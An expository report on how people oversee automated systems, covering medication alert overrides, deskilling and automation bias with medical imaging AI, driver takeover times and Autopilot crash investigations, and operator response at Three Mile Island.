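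This also makes it uncertain how much requiring a reason achieved in Shanghai, especially since a compulsory response had made no difference in Strom's companion trial. Giving a reason can become as perfunctory as the consent that Billings worried about, and the reason is more useful if someone reads it. In Shanghai, a pharmacist who was online could review the reason, but the system issued the prescription if the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds. This is management by exception with very little time to object, and pharmacists reviewed only about 1% of the flagged prescriptions.

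Specific override reasons can also help a hospital fix its alerts. *Evaluation of overridden drug utilization review DUR alerts*, a 2026 study of a pharmacy's override records, recommended more precise options for recording reasons and the removal of low-value warnings, such as those about food. Other alerts have faulty triggers. One alert described in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* was meant to remind doctors admitting a patient to check the patient's usual medication, but it also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

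Reviewing the rules can also reveal missing alerts. The Shanghai software flagged only two to four prescriptions a month for the wrong dose of a steroid nasal spray until pharmacists corrected the rule for children aged 3 to 11 in April 2024. In May the software flagged 3,022. Doctors changed or withdrew most of the prescriptions flagged this way over the year. An override log could not have revealed the gap, because it records only alerts that appeared.

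Removing poor alerts has the best experimental support. Tinka Bakker and colleagues ran a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, which switched in random order to a system that warned only of high-risk drug combinations. After the switch, patients received 12% fewer of these combinations, relative to the number of drugs given. Four of the units had no interaction alerts beforehand, so the result combines the effects of removing bad alerts and introducing good ones. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the researchers published lists of the drug combinations that do and do not need an alert in intensive care, so that other hospitals need not repeat the work.

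Removing some alerts may not by itself make clinicians heed the rest. In one before-and-after study, a hospital switched off its medium-severity drug interaction alerts, and the share of alerted orders in which clinicians accepted the warning rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%. This is because most of a checker's alerts can still be false even after it halves its false alarms.

*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* describes a German hospital that tried something less drastic than deleting alerts. Some alerts there appear only when the doctor presses a button to check the prescription. This avoids interruptions, but a doctor who sees no reason to worry may never press it, so it is a poor choice for the few truly dangerous drug combinations.

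## AI that reads medical images: over-reliance and loss of unaided skill

AI for medical images often marks a suspicious spot while the doctor is still looking, whereas a drug alert appears after the doctor has chosen a drug. Doctors who use the AI tend to find more disease, but experiments have clearly shown that they can follow its mistakes. They may also become worse at finding disease without it, though the evidence for this comes mainly from one Polish study of colonoscopy, which later studies have not confirmed.

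### How AI marks polyps and how clinics measure detection

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining, mostly while pulling the tube back out. The endoscopist looks for polyps, which are small growths, and removes those that could turn into cancer. The main kind to find is the adenoma. A single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas, according to Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. Some never come into the camera's view, and others appear on the screen but the endoscopist does not recognise them.

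AI helps with the second kind of miss. A neural network checks the camera's picture for the shape and structure of polyps and draws a box on the monitor around anything suspicious. The endoscopist decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. The endoscopist also steers the camera, so the AI cannot mark a polyp behind a fold if the camera never shows it.

Clinics measure performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the measure is crude, because a patient with one tiny adenoma counts the same as a patient with five large ones. A clinic's rate can also fall simply because its patients are younger. In the Polish study, endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones.

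Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about eight percentage points. But many of the extra adenomas are very small. According to the 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres (in Tychy, Wodzisław Śląski, Radom and Gorzów Wielkopolski). The centres began using AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021 in a trial that switched it on or off automatically by date, so the same endoscopists worked with it on some days and without it on others.

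The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the centres introduced the AI with those done in the three months afterwards on days when the AI was off. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the AI. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

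| | Before AI, unaided | After AI arrived, unaided | After AI arrived, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, and for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (interval 11% to 47%).

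Detection fell at all four centres, but more for some endoscopists than others. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. For the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The five women therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the drop in detections. The number of advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies, although with so few cases a modest change could have been missed.

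### What else could explain the fall

Chance is a poor explanation for the overall fall, because a difference this large would arise less than 1% of the time if nothing had changed. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if their rates that autumn had been high by luck. But nobody chose the four centres for their high rates, so this kind of luck explains the differences between centres better than it explains the overall fall.

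A heavier workload is a more serious alternative to loss of skill as an explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The study covers 795 colonoscopies from before the centres introduced AI and 1,382 from afterwards, or about 42 and 73 per endoscopist. Hurried endoscopists may withdraw the camera faster and see less, but the researchers could not check this because they had no record of withdrawal times.

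The mix of patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. Adjusting for these differences hardly altered the result. But researchers can adjust only for what clinics record, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. Patients from a waiting list may have been at lower risk in ways the records do not show.

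The detection rate with AI was also lower than the unaided rate before the clinics adopted AI. Hurry or healthier patients would lower the rate this way, because they would affect every colonoscopy that winter. A real loss of skill could also lower it, since the endoscopist still has to steer the camera and judge what it shows. Comparable clinics that never adopted AI would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study had none.

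Reduced effort is harder to distinguish from lost skill. The endoscopists knew whether the AI was on, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who are used to its help become less motivated and less focused without it. Such a change could reverse much faster than a loss of the ability to recognise an adenoma. The endoscopists had also kept practising without AI, which they didn't use in almost half of their colonoscopies in the second period.

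Budzyń and colleagues argue that the endoscopists' skills had not drifted for unrelated reasons, because people with so much experience were unlikely to change much in a few months. But this also counts against deskilling, which would require their skills to change over the same few months.

The same journal published letters about the study in December 2025. In one, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation". They argue that endoscopists who trust the AI to spot polyps may focus less on watching each frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The idea is plausible, but any improvement in how well the Polish endoscopists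 exposed the bowel did not show in their detection rate.

In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried about sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are hard to see and were not counted in the Polish detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues agreed in their reply that the loss might be greater for these lesions. They fairly described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials. Detection probably fell, but the study cannot show how much of the fall the AI caused, or whether anyone lost a skill.

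### Later studies have not found the same loss

The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which does not require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

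| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced group while it was on, but neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six of the 13 did worse afterwards, five did better and two stayed about the same.

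This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a loss. For the experienced group, the result is compatible with a change anywhere between a fall of about five percentage points and a rise of about two. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced group may also have improved with practice, which could hide some deskilling. A measure that excludes the smallest polyps could also miss a decline in finding them.

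The two studies also tested different conditions. The Polish endoscopists were switching between AI and unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's authors, suggest that any loss may disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. That would fit reduced effort better than lost skill. Even a temporary loss would matter to a hospital whose AI failed for one morning, because its endoscopists would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

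Endoscopists at a Japanese hospital worked both with and without AI for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) compared 4,712 matched patients, half of whom had colonoscopies in rooms with AI. Unaided detection did not decline, and it seemed to improve among endoscopists who had started with high detection rates. But endoscopists could have improved for other reasons over the three years.

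AI might even teach beginners to look more carefully. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three endoscopists in Kraków who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera. With only three endoscopists in each group, the result is less certain than the 6,000 patients might suggest. The six experienced Norwegian endoscopists had detection rates ranging from 12% to 37% before they had used any AI, so two groups of three could easily differ by five points whatever their training.

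Budzyń and colleagues also worried that if using AI makes endoscopists worse on days without it, trials that compare days with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. A large study at US Veterans Health Administration hospitals avoids this problem because its control hospitals had no AI devices. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the other 97. The study did not measure how the endoscopists with AI performed without it, and an accompanying editorial warned that AI could hide a trainee's weaknesses until someone takes it away.

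*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study.

### Automation bias, which appears while the AI is on

Deskilling becomes apparent when doctors read images without the AI. Doctors who have lost no skill can still have automation bias, which means being misled by the AI when it is wrong. This bias is easier to study than deskilling because experimenters can supply the wrong advice.

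In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
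|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did about twice as well as the others, but they still rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly. The table does not give the radiologists' accuracy without a suggestion, and nobody's health depended on their answers. On the other hand, they had more reason to distrust a system that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms than they would a commercial product.

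Later work casts doubt on using experience to predict who needs protection. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Feiyang Yu and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Years of experience, specialist training and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who benefited from the assistance. In this study too, wrong AI predictions worsened the radiologists' performance. A hospital would therefore do better to test its own readers than to assume that the senior ones need no protection.

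In colonoscopy, career stage may affect whether doctors use the AI at all. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise*. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every box the AI drew around a suspected polyp. Those in mid-career had learned to ignore false boxes, and most of the oldest group had stopped using the AI because they found it distracting. Thirteen interviews are too few to establish a pattern by age. Some earlier studies had counted 26 or 27 false boxes per colonoscopy, most of them brief. Doctors deal with these much as they deal with nuisance alerts on drug-ordering screens.

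The boxes that the AI draws around suspected polyps may also change where endoscopists look. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists moved their eyes less when the AI was on. If they wait for a box instead of searching, they will miss polyps that the AI misses.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggested that the AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. They saw possible signs of this in the Japanese data, where endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers without AI but only 16 with it. With groups of equal size, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

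The Japanese researchers answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so differences between the patients were a more likely cause. Their answer is persuasive, since a box elsewhere on the screen would hardly make an endoscopist overlook a growth that large. But the same unmeasured differences weaken the study's reassuring result about deskilling.

### When the reader should see the AI's answer

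Two readers are useful because they miss different things. Suppose a radiologist misses 20 cancers in 100 and an AI also misses 20. If their misses are unrelated, they will both miss the same cancer in only four cases. If the radiologist sees the AI's marks first and stops searching wherever there are none, the pair will miss 20 again. Real results fall between the two, partly because some cancers are hard for anyone to see. The number of missed cancers therefore depends on who judges first as well as on how accurate each reader is.

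Showing the AI's marks during the reading, as in colonoscopy, leaves the clinician's judgment least independent of the AI. Colonoscopy uses this design because a polyp may be on the screen for only a moment and the endoscopist has to deal with it during the procedure. Radiologists can go back to a mammogram, so they have more choice about when to see the AI's marks.

One option is for the reader to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to do this were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Answering first helps readers resist bad advice but also leads them to reject some good advice, so it suits tasks where the AI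 is not much better than the reader.

A less intrusive design prompts radiologists to look again only if they have judged a mammogram normal and the AI has rated it highly suspicious. Nora Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied software with this feature in a German study of 463,094 women, and the second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Because the radiologists chose when to use the software, the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it does show that the AI helped radiologists find cancers they had initially missed.

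The AI can also replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram in many European screening programmes. Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women in Stockholm. One radiologist and the AI together found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists. The remaining radiologist still reads without help and keeps practising. Radiologists then settle disputed cases by discussion, and automation bias can return then if they give the AI's opinion too much weight.

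### The MASAI trial: sorting mammograms by risk

The best-tested arrangement uses AI to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers led by Kristina Lång at Lund University randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-risk mammograms, marks on suspicious areas.

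The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Some are cancers that the earlier screening missed.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
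| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. False alarms were about as common with AI (1.5% of women) as without it (1.4%). There were fewer interval cancers with AI, but this could be due to chance, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial does establish that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on interval cancers, which is enough to justify the saving in work. Some of the additional cancers found might never have harmed the women, which is a problem with any more sensitive test.

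MASAI combined sorting by risk with showing marks during the reading, so the effect of each cannot be separated. The trial compared two ways of running a screening programme over a single round and did not test how well radiologists read unaided before and after using AI. Women were assigned at random but radiologists were not, so the concern that readers in the control group had lost skill applies here too. If working with AI had made the radiologists less careful without it, the results of standard screening in the trial would have been worse than before they used AI.

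In the longer term, sorting mammograms by risk could either weaken or help maintain radiologists' skill. They would read far fewer mammograms, and most of those they read alone would be low-risk, with very few cancers. Bainbridge thought people do this kind of watching badly. But radiologists would also spend a larger share of their time on difficult cases, which might help them keep their skills.

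### Practising and testing without the AI

Several commentators on the Polish study recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off, similar to the recency requirements for pilots and reactor operators. They include van de Sande and colleagues and Omer Ahmad of University College London, whose commentary The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies* summarises. But the Polish endoscopists already worked without the AI in almost half of their colonoscopies. If their detection rate fell because of the AI, it did so despite far more unaided practice than any hospital is likely to schedule. Unaided sessions may still help trainees who are learning the skill, but for experienced doctors the sessions need to include some check on performance.

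Van de Sande and colleagues therefore also want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately. A combined figure can rise while unaided skill falls, and the better the AI is, the longer the decline can go unnoticed.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use an economic model to explain why an organisation might deliberately let its staff lose unaided skill. Human skill is worth less while a good automated checker is working, so paying for practice looks wasteful. In their example, an organisation with an excellent checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% after it fails. An organisation with a weaker checker catches 86.8% before a failure and 75.0% after, because it has kept its staff in practice. These percentages follow from assumptions that Gan and Gan chose, so they illustrate the incentive but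 do not predict what a hospital would lose. In the model, promising to retrain staff after a failure also cannot replace existing skill, because training takes time to work.

Radiology is well suited to such checks because old mammograms with known outcomes can serve as test cases. Radiologists in Britain's breast screening programme already read sets of test cases through a scheme called PERFORMS. If the same radiologists took a comparable test without AI every year, starting before their clinic adopted AI, the results would show a decline without putting patients at risk. But the radiologists would know they were being tested, so the results would reveal lost skill more reliably than reduced effort.

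## Time to take over: driver assistance and nuclear control rooms

A driver who has to take over from an automated system may have only seconds, whereas a radiologist who doubts the AI can look at the mammogram again. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 33 metres every second. Nuclear engineers have tried to avoid such short deadlines. Many reactors must be able to go without operator action for the first 30 minutes of an accident, which gives the crew time to work out what is wrong.

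### Watching the road or waiting for a request

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in when necessary. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film while the car monitors the road and issues a takeover request when it reaches its limits.

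A Level 2 driver may get no warning because the system has not detected the hazard. A Level 3 driver gets a warning but may not know what is happening on the road when it comes.

### How long drivers need

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. It measured the time from the takeover request, or the first sign of danger, to the driver's first steering, braking or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages varied widely between test conditions.

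| Takeover time | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|
| 0.69 seconds (fastest condition) | 23 metres |
| 2.7 seconds (average) | 90 metres |
| 10 seconds | 330 metres |
| 19.8 seconds (slowest condition) | 660 metres |

These are only the distances the car travels before the driver does anything. Hard braking from 120 km/h takes roughly another 80 metres, so an average driver needs about 170 metres, or five seconds' warning, to stop short of an obstacle.

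The slowest average takeover time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they may have been able to react sooner. Drivers with more time use it to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. A quick takeover can also be a bad one, with violent braking or steering.

Drivers holding a phone or other device took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over, in which time a car at 120 km/h travels 44 metres. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they faced a takeover. They also seemed to respond about 1.4 seconds faster when the request used a sound or vibration than when it was purely visual, though few studies tested this.

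The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds describes how much the averages differed between test conditions, not how much individual drivers differ, and crashes depend on the slowest drivers. Even if 999 drivers in 1,000 took over in time, a million requests would still result in 1,000 late or missed takeovers. The averages also leave out people who never responded, and only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to say how much time is safe. They cite one review that considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered ten seconds adequate.

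Ten seconds is also the minimum in UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems at up to 130 km/h. After a takeover request the car must keep driving, and if the driver has not responded after at least ten seconds, it slows to a stop. It can begin stopping sooner after a severe failure. The car must also keep checking that the driver is awake and in the seat. These rules are much better than letting the system switch off after ten seconds, although a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger.

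### What investigators found about Autopilot

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Tesla's Autopilot was in use. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), 211 of these were crashes in which the front of the car struck a vehicle, person or object. Thirteen of them were fatal.

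For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 with ten seconds or more, and under two seconds in only eight. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Five seconds is almost twice the average takeover time, so many of these drivers had enough time but were not paying attention.

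Most of these drivers had still passed the car's own attention check. Autopilot judged attention mainly by detecting hands on the steering wheel, which shows little about where the driver is looking. In an earlier group of crashes at emergency scenes, NHTSA found that nine of 11 cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before the collision, and four of those nine gave none at all during that final period of Autopilot use.

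Another 111 crashes look like mode confusion. The drivers had apparently cancelled the automatic steering by moving the wheel, perhaps without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the automatic steering switched off. Other manufacturers' systems paused while the driver steered and then resumed. Tesla's resisted the driver's steering and then switched off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

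The regulator called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to use almost anywhere. It also objected to the name Autopilot, which suggests that the driver is not in control. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name in advertising was misleading.

NHTSA bases its case on how long the hazards were visible and how little the drivers did about them, which is good evidence that the checks were too weak. The evidence does not show whether cars on Autopilot crash more often than cars that people drive themselves. Tesla learns mainly of crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police.

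Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to update their software. The update added alerts and, according to Teslarati, suspended drivers from the automatic steering if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA began reviewing whether the update was enough, after updated cars had crashed and the agency had run preliminary tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the update, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

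In October 2025 the regulator opened a separate investigation into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, after reports of cars running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. The investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles and is examining, among other things, whether drivers get enough warning and time to respond.

### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test a self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away.

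The software repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

The system recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking in such a case, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and the operator was supposed to intervene if necessary. But the system did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been looking down at her phone until about a second before the collision.

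The NTSB identified the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and a failure to guard against complacency. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one. A camera filmed the operators, but managers seldom checked the recordings.

An alert at the moment of detection would have given the operator about twice the average takeover time, but alerting her to every uncertain object would have produced constant nuisance alerts. The Volvo's own emergency braking was a better backup, but Uber had switched it off during computer control to prevent interference. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, and the braking avoided the collision in 17.

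### Whether driver monitoring restores attention

Cameras that track the driver's eyes check attention better than sensors on the steering wheel do, but it is less clear that they make drivers attentive. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more with partial automation, though findings were mixed overall.

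In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, reported on 14 volunteers who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The drivers received 3,858 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles. After the first week, 64% fewer warnings reached the more insistent stages, because the drivers had learned to respond sooner. The institute concluded that reminders change behaviour but do not necessarily produce attentive driving.

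A test-track experiment by Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo (2018) gives a stronger reason for doubt. Seventy-six people supervised a very reliable automated car for about half an hour before it failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 21 of them (28%) hit the object while looking at it, many because they expected the car to avoid it. Monitoring can detect where drivers are looking but not whether they realise they need to act.

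Regulators now require driver monitoring, which should at least detect drivers who are watching a phone. Since July 2026, every new car sold in the European Union has needed a system that warns drivers who look away for too long. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, requires Level 2 systems to check that the driver is engaged and to escalate their warnings if not.

### Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command

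Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as designed. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open.

A light on the control panel showed whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open, but not the valve's actual position. When the signal stopped, the light went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

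The operators could not directly measure the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. As water escaped and the pressure fell, the remaining water began to boil. Steam pushed water up into the tank, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators thought there was too much water, and within five minutes they cut back the emergency pumps that had started automatically.

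More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind. The high temperature of the pipe beyond the relief valve was a useful clue, but the valve had been leaking for some time, so the operators had come to expect a high reading. Someone finally closed a backup valve after about two hours and 20 minutes, at the suggestion of a supervisor who had just arrived, but about half the reactor core melted.

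### How reactors give operators more time

US regulators then required plants to show the relief valve's actual position, using a sensor on the valve or a measurement of flow in the pipe. They also required a single display of the most important safety readings, and instruments to show whether the core is getting enough cooling.

Showing operators what the automation is doing can also help, but not always. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports that this information appeared to help operators when the automation controlled individual components. A further experiment did not find the same benefit when the automation carried out whole procedures.

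Emergency procedures changed too. The old ones were organised by event, so a crew had to diagnose the problem, such as a burst pipe, before it could choose the right instructions. With symptom-based procedures, the crew checks a series of conditions in order of importance, such as whether the nuclear reaction has stopped and whether the core is being cooled. Each failed check requires an action, even if nobody yet knows the cause. At Three Mile Island, the low pressure and hot water would have required the crew to add more cooling water, whether or not anyone suspected the valve. The 737 MAX crews, by contrast, had to recognise a runaway stabiliser before they could use the checklist for it.

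Better displays and procedures still depend on working instruments. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, flooding cut the power to the control panels, and for hours many of those in charge believed that an emergency condenser was cooling Unit 1 when it had largely stopped working.

The other response is to design the plant so that nobody has to act quickly. Under the 30-minute criterion, long established in Germany, automatic systems must control the accidents a plant is designed for without needing the operator to act in the first half-hour. A US industry standard instead calculates the time allowed for operator action from the type of event and the number of steps required.

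| System | Time before a person has to act | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 car | No guaranteed warning | The car may drive into the hazard |
| Level 3 car under UN Regulation 157 | Normally at least 10 seconds | The car keeps driving, then stops if nobody responds |
| Reactor meeting the 30-minute criterion | 30 minutes | Automatic systems control the accident |
| Westinghouse AP1000 reactor | 72 hours | Gravity and natural circulation cool the reactor |

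In a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann estimated that a trained crew would almost always diagnose an abnormal event within half an hour. They put the chance of failure at one in ten after ten minutes, one in 100 after 20 and one in 1,000 after 30. These figures came largely from expert judgement, so the trend is more reliable than the exact numbers.

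Such an allowance means operators do not have to act, but it does not stop them from doing the wrong thing. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island would probably have kept the core covered if the crew had left them running. Time therefore helps only if the displays let operators understand the plant.

A car at 120 km/h covers 60 kilometres in half an hour, so carmakers cannot give drivers the half-hour that nuclear operators get to respond. They can still apply the principle by making the car responsible for reaching a safe state if nobody responds. Level 2 systems generally leave that responsibility with the driver, even when a hazard appears two seconds ahead.

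### Does more automation make takeover worse?

Human-factors researchers disagree about whether a higher level of automation makes people worse at taking over. The idea that it does is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, citing their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. In those experiments, more automation went with better performance and lower workload while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more of it tended to do worse and had poorer situation awareness.

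The meta-analysis used a rank correlation, from −1 to 1, to show how consistently performance rose or fell with the level of automation. Higher levels went with better normal performance (0.51) but worse performance after a failure (−0.34). The harm seemed greatest when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing the action. Among experiments that compared levels on either side of that boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but that figure appears to come from only two experiments. Most of the 18 experiments tested students, and only three used experts.

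*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the predicted trade-offs of automation with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator. The crews followed procedures using a computer system that did varying amounts of the work. Situation awareness improved as the system did more, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

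Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, also listed six experiments in realistic settings, including two of their own. Five measured situation awareness, and none of those found a significant fall as automation increased. One of their own experiments, which tested mostly engineers working alone, found that people did routine work faster with automated procedures but found no effect on how they handled failures.

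Wickens and colleagues replied that the study with licensed crews had tested how they handled a plant fault, not how they took over from failed automation. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the automated procedure system kept working. A system that helps crews manage faults might well help them manage this one. To test takeover, the researchers would have had to make the procedure system itself break down or recommend a wrong step.

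They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, as happened at Three Mile Island. The study had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. The crews reported more difficulty staying involved when the system did more, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning answered these criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

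The objection about what failed matters most because it means both sets of results can be right. More automation may help when the plant has a fault and hurt when the automation itself fails. But that distinction is harder to draw outside the laboratory, where automation may keep working on bad data or do what its designers intended in a situation they did not foresee. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson used three aviation events to argue that researchers often define failure too narrowly.

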